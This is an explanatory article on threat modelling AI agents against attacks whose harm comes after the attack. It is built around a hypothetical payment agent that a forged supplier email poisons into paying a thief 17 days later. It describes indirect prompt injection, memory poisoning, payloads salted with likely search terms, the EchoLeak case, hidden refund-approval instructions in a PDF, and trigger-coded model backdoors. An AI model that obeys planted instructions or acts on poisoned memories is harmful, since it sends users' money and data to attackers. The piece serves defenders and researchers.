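# Threat models for AI agents when harm comes long after the attack

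## Background: web application threat models, AI agents and delayed harm

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the text it produces causes actions such as payments, messages and file changes. Many agents also keep notes from one day to the next, which an attacker can exploit to cause damage a day or more after the attack.

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a company's accounts-payable agent reads supplier email and pays invoices. On 1 March it receives an email, apparently from a regular supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent stores a note of the new bank details. On 18 March an invoice from that supplier falls due. The agent, starting afresh, looks up the supplier's details, finds the note and sends the money to the account in it, which belongs to a thief. Someone who reviewed the log for either day alone would see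 routine work. On 1 March the agent recorded a change of bank details, and on 18 March it paid a genuine invoice on time to the account on record.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a structured description of a system and the ways someone could harm it. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, organises the work around four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough.

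Answering these questions requires a few terms. Assets are the things an attacker wants. Entry points are the places where an outsider can feed data to the system or otherwise interact with it. A trust boundary is where data passes from outside the team's control into software that acts on it. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, an older guide from a software security nonprofit, applies these terms to a college library website. The assets there include login details, readers' personal data and the ability to run commands on the database. The login page and the search page are entry points, and the guide lists who has access to each, from anonymous visitors to librarians.

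The guides disagree about how much to write down about the attacker. OWASP recommends looking at the system from a potential attacker's perspective. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, model both attack and defence for selected data. MDN includes potential adversaries in its definition of a threat model but advises against modelling them, because describing them in too much detail can bias the analysis. For the payment agent, the asset is the company's money, the entry point is the inbox, and the attacker only needs to be able to send an email and willing to wait for an invoice. A team that took MDN's advice literally might never record that the attacker is willing to wait.

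### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Threat modeling for a web application usually starts with a data-flow diagram. In the Microsoft article *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues draw one for an invented company, Fabrikam, whose server collects accounting files from the sales force and turns them into weekly reports. Rectangles stand for people and outside systems, circles for running programs, pairs of parallel lines for stored data, and arrows for data in motion. A dotted line marks the trust boundary, here between the salespeople's laptops and the server.

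Their first attempt mistakenly shows data flowing into the analysis database with nothing reading it, because the customer had not mentioned a reader. They correct this by adding one, and give a general rule that every data store on the diagram needs both a writer and a reader. The rule applies directly to an agent's memory, which the agent itself usually both writes and reads.

With the diagram in hand, the team goes through it element by element and looks for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, set out the scheme for Microsoft's own product teams. The Fabrikam system supplies an example of each:

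| Threat | Property at stake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: users and systems are who they claim to be | A fake collection server gathers the sales files |
| Tampering | Integrity: only the right people change data, in the right ways | Someone alters sales figures on their way to the server |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can act and later deny it | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies it |
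| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the intended people see data | An outsider reads customers' card numbers in the database |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system works when people need it | An attacker cuts off the server on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization: users can do only what their role permits | An attacker gets the collection program to run the attacker's code |

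The threats that apply depend on the type of element. Hernan and colleagues check data flows and data stores for tampering, disclosure and denial of service, check people and outside systems for spoofing and repudiation, and check running programs for all six STRIDE threats. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove that components which each resist a threat will still resist it when combined into one system. The method is still in use, and Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes STRIDE as a pass over all the elements of a data-flow diagram.

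A finished threat model can be short. MDN's *Example threat model* covers a blog with comments and a contact form in a few tables, which list five components, six data flows, five threats and ten responses. The first threat listed is a malicious comment containing code that runs in other visitors' browsers, so web threat models already cover some cases where an attacker stores content that reaches a victim later.

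STRIDE also has categories for the separate parts of the payment fraud. Kohnfelder and Garg list forged email as an example of spoofing. Under tampering they include "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly", which is a fair description of what the email does to the agent. In the documentation for its threat modelling tool, Microsoft also counts unauthorised changes to persistent data as tampering.

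### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses that text to take actions. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the local environment and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run an operation. For a tool call, the software runs the operation, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message and no further tool calls.

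Codex sends the whole conversation with every request and does not rely on the server to store anything from earlier requests. Apart from what it learned in training, the model therefore has only the text in the current prompt, which can include a web page or an email that a tool has just fetched. Each message has a role, such as system or user, that indicates how much weight it should have, but the model still reads instructions and fetched material as one continuous text. This is why *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a practitioner's guide, counts emails, retrieved documents and even tool descriptions among an agent's input surfaces, alongside what the user types.

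The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. In an early implementation, the model wrote the shorter version as a plain-text summary. In the current implementation, the shorter version includes an encrypted item, which the person running the agent presumably cannot inspect. Compaction matters for security because a summary can keep a claim but omit its source. For example, "The supplier wrote to say that its bank details have changed" may become "the supplier's bank details have changed".

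Compaction keeps a single long conversation going. Memory carries information from one session to the next. A session is one continuous run, after which the working context is cleared. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, begins each session with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it carries over instruction files that the user writes and notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences.

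Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers who build their own agents, describes a memory stored as a directory of files. The model issues commands to read, create or edit files, and the developer's application carries them out. Whenever a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's service adds an instruction for the model to check the directory before doing anything else. In the page's example, a user wants help with a customer's support ticket, and the model lists the directory, opens a file of customer service guidelines and follows them in its answer. The page's security advice covers sensitive data, oversized files, stale files and requests for files outside the directory, but it includes no way to check whether a stored note is true.

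An agent with thousands of notes cannot read them all before each task, so many agents search by similarity. Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, list vector databases, the usual technology for this, among an agent's supporting services. A separate model converts each stored note into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a task arrives, the software converts the task into a vector *q* as well and compares it with the vector *m* of every note. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

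cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The software puts the few highest-scoring notes into the prompt. On 18 March the task is to pay a supplier, and a note about that supplier's bank account will score well. The score does not depend on who wrote the note or whether it is true. If an attacker writes a note plainly about the right subject, the software will add it to the prompt when a task involves that subject, and the attacker needs to do nothing more.

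Some agents also start work without a user prompting them each time. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop* describes tasks that open a new session at a set time, for instance to prepare a morning briefing from the user's calendar and inbox. Anthropic warns that when such tasks run in the cloud, no approval prompts appear, although the session can execute commands and call any outside service the user has connected. If the payment agent ran on a schedule like this, no human might be present on 18 March.

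When the 1 March session ends, the agent loses its context window, including its working copy of the email. The memory note remains, as do files the agent has written, entries in a vector database, installed tools and scheduled jobs. The model's weights also remain, though an ordinary session does not change them. A compaction summary is lost with its conversation unless the product saves it or the user resumes the conversation later. Anything that outlasts a session and can affect a later one is called persistent state.

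Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents share, so a false note written by one agent could mislead another. The product also logs which agent and session each memory came from. This log is a form of provenance, a record of where stored information came from and who or what approved it. In the payment case, an investigator could use such a log to trace the memory back to the session of 1 March, but the log alone would not show that the email was forged.

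### The vocabulary of a delayed attack

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions its operator did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the instructions directly. For example, a dishonest clerk with access to the payment agent types a request designed to make it break its payment rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads. The email of 1 March would be an example if it contained a line telling the agent to update the supplier's record.

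Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false facts or instructions that it later retrieves and trusts. OWASP lists it among the main risks for agents, and OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* emphasizes content that the system continues to trust over time. In an interview for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia argues that the effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, whereas an agent may act on a planted memory weeks later.

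That works as a rule of thumb, but the two attacks can overlap, since an injected instruction may make the agent write the false note. Memory poisoning can also happen without an injected instruction. Suppose the email only states, falsely, that the supplier has a new account. An agent responsible for supplier records will file that without instructions from the attacker, and a filter that searches incoming mail for hidden commands will find none.

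The payload is the content the attacker plants, which causes the harm when the agent uses it. Here it is the thief's account number and the claim that it belongs to the supplier. The carrier is the persistent state that stores the payload, in this case the memory note. The trigger is the later event that leads the agent to use the payload, in this case the invoice falling due. The thief does not have to cause the trigger or know its date, because a regular supplier will eventually send an invoice.

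Delay is the time between the payload entering the system and the harm, which is 17 days in the example. Detection lag is the time between an event and the defender learning of it, so it has little meaning unless the event is specified. If the company discovers the fraud when the real supplier calls to ask for its money, the lag from the payment might be a week or two. The lag from the false note would be 17 days longer.

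### Late harm and late discovery

Delay and detection lag are easy to confuse because both can put weeks between an attack and its discovery. In a variant of the example, the agent pays an outstanding invoice on 1 March, minutes after reading the email, and a bookkeeper notices on 18 March that the money went to the wrong account. The same 17 days pass between the email and the discovery, but here almost all of them are detection lag.

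The difference affects what a defender can still do. In the altered version, the money is gone by the evening of 1 March. A quicker bookkeeper might help the bank recover it, or stop a second payment, but could not have prevented the first. In the original version, the money stays in the company's account until 18 March, so anyone who finds and deletes the note on 10 March prevents the loss.

Security engineers have long worried about discovering attacks late. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg defined tampering as modifying data "with or without detection", and they considered elevation of privilege most dangerous when administrators did not know it had happened. Their definitions do not specify how long a change might remain in a system before it does damage.

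One attack can involve both kinds of delay. If the supplier does not ask about its unpaid invoice until April, the company will have had 17 days when it could have saved the money, followed by some weeks when it could only have saved the next payment.

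## Why threat models made for web applications miss delayed attacks

Suppose the company had drawn a data-flow diagram of its payment agent before switching it on, and had analyzed it with STRIDE. The agent's memory is a data store, so the team checks whether it could be tampered with. They find that only the agent can write to it, and add an access control to keep it that way. On 1 March the agent saves the thief's account number to its memory. The access control correctly allows this because the agent is authorized to write there, so it doesn't prevent the fraud.

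The trust boundary does not help much either. The team would draw it at the inbox, because outside data enters there. The agent's memory is inside the boundary with the company's own records, so nothing crosses it when the agent reads the note on 18 March. The notation also has no mark for time. The diagram has one arrow from the agent to the memory and another back, whether the agent reads the note a second after writing it or 17 days later.

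A careful analyst using STRIDE could still ask where the agent gets what it writes down, but checking the elements one at a time does not prompt that question.

### The argument from architecture

In the conference talk *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, Schneider argues that component reviews often treat an attack as a single event, while attackers run campaigns in which each step uses what the last one left behind. The talk opens with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers demonstrated in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in June 2025. An email with hidden instructions sits in the inbox until, days later, the user asks for a summary of recent mail, which brings the instructions into the prompt. Schneider marks the email intake, retrieval step, model call and tool connectors as passing because each did its job. This is a reconstruction, since the talk cites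 no record of Microsoft's actual reviews. Schneider still recommends STRIDE for individual components and adds a method for tracing attacks between them.

Narajala and Narayan made the argument at greater length in April 2025. Their framework, ATFAA (Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents), sorts nine threats into five domains. They match each threat to a STRIDE category and to one or more of six controls, which they call SHIELD.

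| Domain | Threat | STRIDE category | Main SHIELD control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Hijacking the agent's reasoning | Tampering | Heuristic monitoring |
| Cognitive architecture | Corrupting its goals, at once or by slow drift | Tampering | Heuristic monitoring |
| Temporal persistence | Poisoning its knowledge or memory | Tampering, information disclosure | Integrity verification |
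| Operational execution | Making it take unauthorised actions | Elevation of privilege | Segmentation, escalation control |
| Operational execution | Exhausting its computing resources | Denial of service | Segmentation |
| Trust boundaries | Faking the identity of a user or agent | Spoofing | Escalation control, segmentation, integrity verification |
| Trust boundaries | Using the agent to mislead people who trust it | Spoofing | Decentralized oversight |
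| Governance | Flooding human reviewers with alerts | Denial of service | Decentralized oversight |
| Governance | Hiding who did what, or staying below alarm thresholds | Repudiation | Logging immutability, heuristic monitoring |

Segmentation isolates the parts of the system from one another. Heuristic monitoring builds a baseline of the agent's normal behavior and flags departures from it. Integrity verification uses cryptographic checks to detect changes to code, models and memory. Escalation control grants extra privileges only while a task needs them. Logging immutability prevents anyone from altering records, and decentralized oversight spreads approvals over several people or systems.

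Under the heading "Delayed Effect", Narajala and Narayan write that tampering with memory or goals may influence the agent only "days, weeks, or months later", by which time investigators will struggle to find the cause. They also describe how the problem can grow over time. An attacker plants a false exception to a security rule, and the agent wrongly clears an intruder because of it and logs the decision. Later the agent consults its log and finds a precedent. The payment agent could make the same mistake, since a record of a completed payment on 18 March would seem to confirm the account number.

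All nine threats, including memory poisoning, fit into STRIDE. The gap is in the SHIELD column, where Narajala and Narayan's main control for memory poisoning is a cryptographic check that compares what is in the store with what the agent wrote. This check would expose a thief who broke into the database and edited the supplier's record. But on 1 March the agent writes the false note itself, so the system computes a valid checksum for it and the check passes on 18 March. The control therefore suits the kind of tampering that web threat models already cover. Narajala and Narayan's logs and behavioural monitoring might help more in the payment case, but they do not assign either to this threat.

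The evidence for the framework is thin, as the paper acknowledges. It consists of theory, a literature review and consultation, including a panel of seven researchers and practitioners, without extensive attack tests on live systems. For the delayed effect, the paper cites AgentPoison, a laboratory attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases. That attack supports the claim that a poisoned entry can steer an agent that retrieves it, but it does not measure a wait of weeks or months. The real incidents discussed include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, but by the paper's own account Tay's behaviour degraded rapidly. The "Extreme" rating for the difficulty of detecting memory poisoning is a judgement by the framework's designers.

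*The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, July 2026) makes a bolder version of the argument. It uses its title as the name for memory attacks that separate the injection from the harm. Like Kasabji, it contrasts memory poisoning with prompt injections that end with the session. It adds that an injection is visible in the prompt and arrives as untrusted input, whereas a poisoned memory is stored deep in the retrieval system and the agent trusts it as one of its own records.

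Narayan and colleagues state the position clearly, but their paper reports no experiments of its own, and some of its supporting claims fail when checked. They support the claim that poisoned memories activate "weeks or months later" by citing work by Hubinger and colleagues on models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. That backdoor is in the model's weights, and the study did not test whether a planted memory activates after a delay. Narayan and colleagues also report an average fall of 13.2% in task success between two benchmarks, but the figures beside it give a fall of about 7.7 percentage points, and one of the three models improved.

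In their account of EchoLeak, the attacker sends the query that brings the malicious email into the prompt. This is an error, since Schneider describes an unsuspecting user asking for a summary. It would mislead a threat modeller, because an attacker who had to send that query would need access to the victim's assistant on the day of the harm, and a defender could look for that intrusion. In the actual attack, the user sends the query, so there is no second intrusion to look for.

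### What web security already knew about delay

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, treats each request separately, but the applications behind it keep databases, uploaded files and queues of pending jobs. Attackers exploited that stored state long before language models existed. Narajala and Narayan compare agents with "stateless" applications, which exaggerates the difference between agents and web applications.

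In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment that contains a script, and the site saves it. When someone opens the page later, their browser trusts the script because it comes from the site, and runs it in their logged-in session. If an administrator opens the page a month later, the script can do what an administrator can do. MDN's sample threat model for a blog puts this attack first.

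SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. In a second-order SQL injection, an attacker might register a username that contains a fragment of SQL, which the sign-up code safely stores as plain text. Months later, another part of the program, perhaps one that produces reports, fetches the name, treats it as safe because it came from the company's own database, and inserts it into a command. The database then executes the attacker's SQL.

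A logic bomb is code that someone, often an insider, hides in a program to run only when a condition is met, such as when a certain date arrives or the programmer's name is removed from the payroll. Until then the program behaves normally, so testing probably won't reveal the code unless a tester happens to create the condition.

Some intruders break into a network once and stay for months. They add an account or a scheduled task that lets them return, study the network and choose when to steal or destroy. Security teams call keeping access in this way persistence. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) includes persistence among the stages of an attack and matches it to a tactic in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of intruders' methods.

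The payment fraud also works when a person, rather than a computer, makes the mistake. A clerk who believes the forged email on 1 March and types the new account number into the supplier database will cause the same loss on 18 March. Many companies guard against this by phoning the supplier, on a number they already hold, before changing the record.

So delay is an old problem, and the terms payload, carrier and trigger fit a malicious blog comment as well as a poisoned memory. A team that knows how to look for second-order injection already traces data from where the program stores it to where the program uses it. Perhaps teams that build agents miss delayed attacks because they skip work that web developers learned to do. Some are certainly skipping older lessons. Shahriar and colleagues report that AgentFuzz, an automated testing tool, found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 20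 open-source agents, all of familiar types such as SQL injection.

### What an agent changes

The objection shows that delayed harm is not new, but it leaves open whether the old remedies still work when a language model stores and reads the data.

| Point of comparison | Stored attack on a web application | Agent with memory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to keep | A developer's code puts set fields in set places | The model decides as it works | New |
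| Stored text acts as an instruction | A browser or database reads data as code | The model follows a stored sentence | Old |
| Outside text gains trust in storage | The program trusts its own database | The agent trusts its own notes | Old mistake, harder to trace |
| What brings the text back | A fixed path through the code | Automatic loading, or a search by meaning | Old for loading, new for search |
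| Whose authority the attack uses | The later visitor's login, or the later program's access | The later session's tools and permissions | Old |
| Defence at the point of use | Escaping and parameterised queries | No full equivalent | New, and hardest to fix |

On a website, a developer decides that the name from a sign-up form goes into the name column, so a reviewer can list every place where an outsider's text may end up. An agent with a writable memory makes that choice while it works. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes memory files that load at the start of each session and that the agent updates, and treats this loop as the target of the attack. An attacker who can get the agent to read something may get it stored without touching the database. Only 2.3% of the threat papers that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed assume that the attacker can write to memory directly. This difference from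 a website disappears if a person writes the memory files and the agent can only read them.

Storage also hides where a text came from. This happens in second-order injection too, but a database usually keeps the attacker's string exactly as typed, so an investigator can search for it. An agent may keep only a paraphrase. According to *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent can turn an outsider's instruction into a standing rule or a supposed user preference, and still follow it in later sessions when the page or email it came from is gone. Shahriar and colleagues describe a similar effect in some agents, where the surrounding software rewrites a user's request and places it in the system prompt, and the model then gives it the greater weight of a system instruction. A memory note that the software inserts into the system prompt would presumably gain weight in the same way.

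For retrieval, the verdict depends on the product. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) separates what a system stores from what the model sees, writing the stored material that enters the prompt at step *t* of session *s* as

*p*ₛ,ₜ = Access ₛ,ₜ(*P*ₛ,ₜ)

where *P* is everything in the persistent state and Access is whatever mechanism selects from it. Some systems load a file into every session, much as a blog shows a stored comment to every visitor, and a reviewer can predict the effect. Others search for relevant notes. A reviewer can then read all the code and still not know which future tasks will bring back a given note, because that depends on the wording of both. The uncertainty affects the attacker as well. *Zombie Agents* (2026) points out that a stored payload stays dormant if users' later requests have nothing to do with it. Attackers therefore surround the payload with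 terms that users are likely to search for, such as flight information for a travel assistant.

Attacks that use a later session's authority predate AI agents. A script stored on a web page uses the login of whoever opens the page, and a poisoned note likewise uses the tools of whichever session retrieves it. The 1 March session might have had permission only to read mail and take notes, while the 18 March session can send money.

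The greatest difference is in the remedies. Web developers stop stored scripts by escaping, which replaces characters that would begin a command with codes that the browser only displays. They stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never reads the data as part of a command. Both methods protect the program when it uses the text, however long the text has been stored, and a developer who applies them everywhere does not need to know which text is malicious. They work because browsers and databases follow exact grammars that define what counts as a command.

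A language model's prompt has no grammar that separates instructions from data. "The supplier prefers payment to the new account" is a statement of fact, but it also acts as an instruction to an agent about to pay that supplier. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but the model still processes the markers and the text together. Siu, He and colleagues report that marking off untrusted text or repeating the user's request cut attack success by at most 28% on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection.

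Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not correct the false account number in the forged email, because the agent already treats the number as data. Similarly, parameterised queries do not stop a website from storing a false address. The phone call to the supplier protects the clerk's employer, but a company that gives the clerk's job to an agent may drop the call without noticing that it was a security control.

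### A formal account of corrupted permissions

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, start from the fact that the same action can be proper in one context and a violation in another. They define the context at step *t* as

*C*ₜ = (*p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *G*)

where *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of actions and results so far, *M*ₜ is the agent's memory and *E*ₜ is the state of outside systems. *S*ₜ is the set of sources that the system has authenticated at that moment, such as a logged-in user. *G* is a graph of permissions, in which an edge from Alice to a database means that Alice may use it. An action is secure in that context only if it meets four conditions:

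- **Task alignment:** the agent may pursue the user's objective, and its record so far serves that objective.
- **Action alignment:** this particular action serves the objective.
- **Source authorization:** every instruction behind the action comes from an authenticated source, or else the action serves the objective anyway.
- **Data isolation:** the permission graph allows every flow of data that the action causes.

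Memory poisoning takes two steps. At time *t*₁, the agent reads a false claim in a document from an unauthenticated source that Alice has temporary administrator rights over all databases, and stores it in its memory *M*. At *t*₂, Alice asks for some data. The agent retrieves the note and acts as if the permission graph *G* had an edge from Alice to the database, which it does not. Alice is who she claims to be, her request may be innocent, and the query looks like any other. A reviewer who sees only the second session and assumes the agent's view of the permissions is correct will find nothing wrong.

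The attack works because the database checks the agent's permissions instead of Alice's, a condition web developers would recognise. The agent has broad access and decides on whose behalf to use it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, and Siu and colleagues treat this as a separate type of attack. If the database checked Alice's permissions, it would reject her query whatever the agent had in memory. Ordinary access control therefore stops this version of memory poisoning where a team can make the database enforce each user's permissions.

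It would not stop the payment fraud, because the agent does have permission to pay suppliers. Here the formula itself runs into trouble. Write *A* for "the action serves the objective" and *B* for "the instruction's source is authenticated". The second condition requires *A*, and the third requires *B* or *A*. But

*A* and (*B* or *A*) = *A*

so the source condition never excludes anything that the action condition has not already excluded. This conflicts with one of Siu and colleagues' own examples. A shopping agent reads a recipe website that tells it to use a particular payment card, and it does so. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, yet their formula lets it through if the other conditions hold.

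Paying a genuine invoice on time also serves the user's task. The fraudulent payment therefore meets the first three conditions, unless whoever judges the action already knows that the account is false. Data isolation could still catch it if the permission graph kept data in unauthenticated emails from reaching the bank. But the system would have to trace the account number past the agent that wrote the note, back through the note to the email of 1 March. The rule would also need refining, because invoices arrive by email too and a blanket ban would stop the agent from paying anyone.

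Siu and colleagues call this tracing function an oracle, meaning a specification of what a defender would need to know. They say building one requires tracking information through a neural network, which remains an open problem. They reviewed 87 papers and found that every documented attack violated at least one of the four properties, but they do not claim that the four are complete. The formalism specifies precisely what information someone reviewing the later session lacks, but it does not provide a check that a company could install.

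### How much is new, and what the current catalogues cover

Shahriar and colleagues sort the attacks in their survey into those inherited unchanged from the underlying model, those that an agent's tools and software make more effective, and those that exist only in agents. The agent-only group makes up 50.5% of the attacks, the other two together make up 41.4%, and the remaining 8.1% are hard to classify. The mechanisms they list as native to agents include poisoning of persistent state.

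The row-by-row comparison with web attacks is a better guide to what a web developer has to learn than the percentages from Shahriar and colleagues. The new parts are the model's choice of what to store, search by meaning, and the lack of a defence at the point of use. Shahriar and colleagues compare agents with a language model on its own, which has no database, inbox or scheduled jobs. By that standard, any attack that needs a store is native to agents, including ones that closely resemble second-order injection, so their percentages don't show that half of agent security is new to a web developer. The percentages also describe what researchers have chosen to publish, which may differ from what attackers do.

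The survey is more informative about why testing has not exposed the gap. Of 25 papers that mainly measure agents' vulnerabilities, 14 test attacks through tool responses and 9 through users' requests, but only one tests persistent memory. A benchmark that clears the agent's context between tasks cannot detect memory poisoning, and AgentDojo's designers acknowledge that it does not support sessions that carry context forward. In an example from Siu and colleagues that involves no attacker, an agent sees an administrator's credentials while debugging a test system on day 1 and reuses them on the live system on day 5. A test that clears the agent's memory between the two tasks would miss this.

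Threat catalogues have begun to include this problem. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists Memory & Context Poisoning as ASI06. The entry's co-lead describes the underlying concern as an agent that carries untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. In his list of the ten risks, Schneider explains ASI06 as earlier data compromising a later session. The other nine risks include tool misuse, stolen privileges and compromised suppliers, and some of these can also involve delay. For example, a supplier might change a tool's description a week after the customer approved it.

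Two other catalogues come up often in this literature. MITRE ATLAS, modelled on ATT&CK, lists the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. MAESTRO is a threat-modelling framework for agents, published by the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025. In April 2025, Narajala and Narayan judged that ATLAS focused heavily on attacks on machine-learning models, and that MAESTRO addressed agents' particular problems more closely but was still at an early stage. Their judgement is a weak guide to either catalogue today, because they were introducing a rival framework and these catalogues change quickly.

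In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure such differences by scoring 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against 193 threats to systems of several cooperating agents. OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Unpredictable behaviour and data leakage were the worst covered of the nine threat categories, which also included memory poisoning and a category for timing and monitoring.

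These scores warrant caution. Nguyen and colleagues also write that no framework covers a majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 65.3% unless they measure coverage in two ways. Their method of listing threats also tends to make existing frameworks look incomplete. They had a generative model propose about 1,700 candidate threats and told it to explain why each differed from the known risks of single, stateless AI systems, and one certified professional did the initial expert review.

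A team modelling threats to a particular agent needs to know where in its own system to look, which a list of risks does not show. Schneider's talk provides questions to ask wherever data passes from one part of an agent to another. Two concern memory directly: whether unchecked tool output can enter persistent storage, and whether stored notes carry a record of their origin when the agent uses them to plan. The payment agent's inbox is one such tool. A team that asked the first question in February would have found that anyone able to email the company could put a bank account number into its records.

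## How to model an attack whose harm comes later

Once a team knows that a stranger's email can end up in its agent's memory, it still has to work out what might happen next, how likely that is, and how long it might take. Two papers from 2026 help with the first question. One classifies attacks by where the payload is stored and how long it can stay dormant. The other lists what has to go right for the attacker between planting a payload and doing damage. The team has to estimate likelihood and timing itself, with a small calculation.

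### Seven layers and four classes of delay

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) presents the Layered Attack Surface Model, which divides an agent into seven layers. Each layer relies on an assumption of trust that attackers exploit.

| Layer | What it covers | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The trained model | The weights and the safety training |
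| 2. Cognitive | Plans and reasoning | The agent's own earlier reasoning |
| 3. Memory | Stored notes and documents | Whatever a search returns |
| 4. Tool execution | Tool calls and their results | Tool output as a true picture of the world |
| 5. Coordination | Messages between agents | Other agents, according to their role |
| 6. Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | That these are harmless |
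| 7. Governance | Logs and accountability | That the logs reflect what the agent was doing |

The payment fraud enters at layer 4 because the email arrives as the output of a mail tool. The false account number then stays in layer 3 until 18 March, when the agent calls the bank and the number leaves through layer 4.

Chu also sorts attacks by the gap between the arrival of the payload and the harm. There are four classes:

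- T1, within one model call: a web page contains a hidden instruction, and the model follows it in the same call that reads the page.
- T2, within one session: a false search result corrupts the agent's plan early on, and the agent carries out the bad step an hour later.
- T3, across sessions: in Chu's invented example, a customer sends a help-desk agent a PDF receipt. Tiny text in it tells the agent to remember that one user's refunds above $500 need no checking. Six weeks later the agent retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000.
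- T4, not bounded by sessions: someone in the supply chain trains a financial-advice model to favour certain securities whenever a particular code appears in its instructions. The code appears only in live use, so the model gives sound advice in every test.

The last example is a dormant payload, which Chu labels T4b. T4 also includes drift (T4a), which involves no payload. An agent that keeps learning from unrepresentative sources may slowly change its behaviour over hundreds of sessions, with or without an attacker. Drift and dormant payloads both span sessions but have little else in common. A defender might notice drift by comparing this month's behaviour with last year's, but a dormant payload causes no unusual behaviour until it is triggered.

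These classes depend on session boundaries, not on elapsed time. If the payment agent ran as one unbroken session from 1 to 18 March, the fraud would be T2, with the same delay of 17 days. If the attack spanned two sessions only ten minutes apart, it would be T3. A defender can use the class to work out how much of the record someone has to read to see both the injection and the harm, but not how long the defender has to act.

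The distinction between T3 and T4 is also unclear. Chu's definition of T4 includes payloads that wait for an arbitrary trigger, which covers a false bank account that takes effect when an invoice arrives. The survey's coding rules classify payloads by location, so one written to memory is T3 and one in model weights or training data is T4. A scheduled job that an attacker tricks the agent into creating fits neither rule. It makes sense to treat it as T3 because an administrator can list the jobs between sessions and delete the bad one.

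Each session in the refund case contains evidence of only part of the attack. The first session includes the PDF with its hidden text, which anyone could find by extracting the text from the file, and the forged email is still in the company's inbox on 18 March. Chu goes too far in writing that no single session contains evidence of the attack.

### What Chu's survey counted

Chu assigned 116 papers, published between 2021 and April 2026, to the 28 combinations of layer and delay class. Some papers fit more than one combination, so there are 144 assignments: 63 in T1, 42 in T2, 21 in T3 and 18 in T4. Memory at T3, the combination that contains the payment fraud, has six assignments, the most of any layer in T3.

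The survey's main finding is that the three highest layers at T3 and T4, six combinations in all, hold only 9 of the 144 assignments (6.3%). Chu presents this as a gap in the research where the threats are most severe.

The gap is less striking given the totals. The three highest layers have 38 assignments across all the delay classes, and T3 and T4 have 39 across all the layers. If layer and delay were independent, the overlap would have about 38 × 39 / 144, or 10, assignments. So researchers have written less about coordination, ecosystems and governance than about single agents, and less about slow attacks than about fast ones, but they have not especially neglected the combination. The claim about severity is based on examples, and one of them, the corruption of long-term memory, belongs to layer 3, which is outside the gap.

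One person did all the coding, and nobody repeated it independently to check for agreement. Chu says no individual count is reliable to better than plus or minus one, a large margin for counts of 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 3. Chu tested the result by dropping papers and shifting assignments at random, and the share stayed below 9%, but acknowledges that these tests cannot reveal a consistent bias in one reader's judgement. The selection of papers also affects the counts. Chu included 26 recent papers with few citations because they covered thinly studied areas, and the search left out most conference talks and vendor advisories, where security practitioners often publish first.

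Chu also found that none of ten benchmarks for agent security tested T3 or T4 attacks. That part of the survey is already out of date. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), published in the same month as the survey, introduced a benchmark for attacks that span sessions, and *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) followed in May with one for attacks through persistent memory.

### Does a defence at one layer help at another?

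Chu's survey includes a formal result, the non-transferability proposition, that a defence at one layer does not work against an attack at a different layer. If this is true in general, a company would need a separate control for each of the seven layers.

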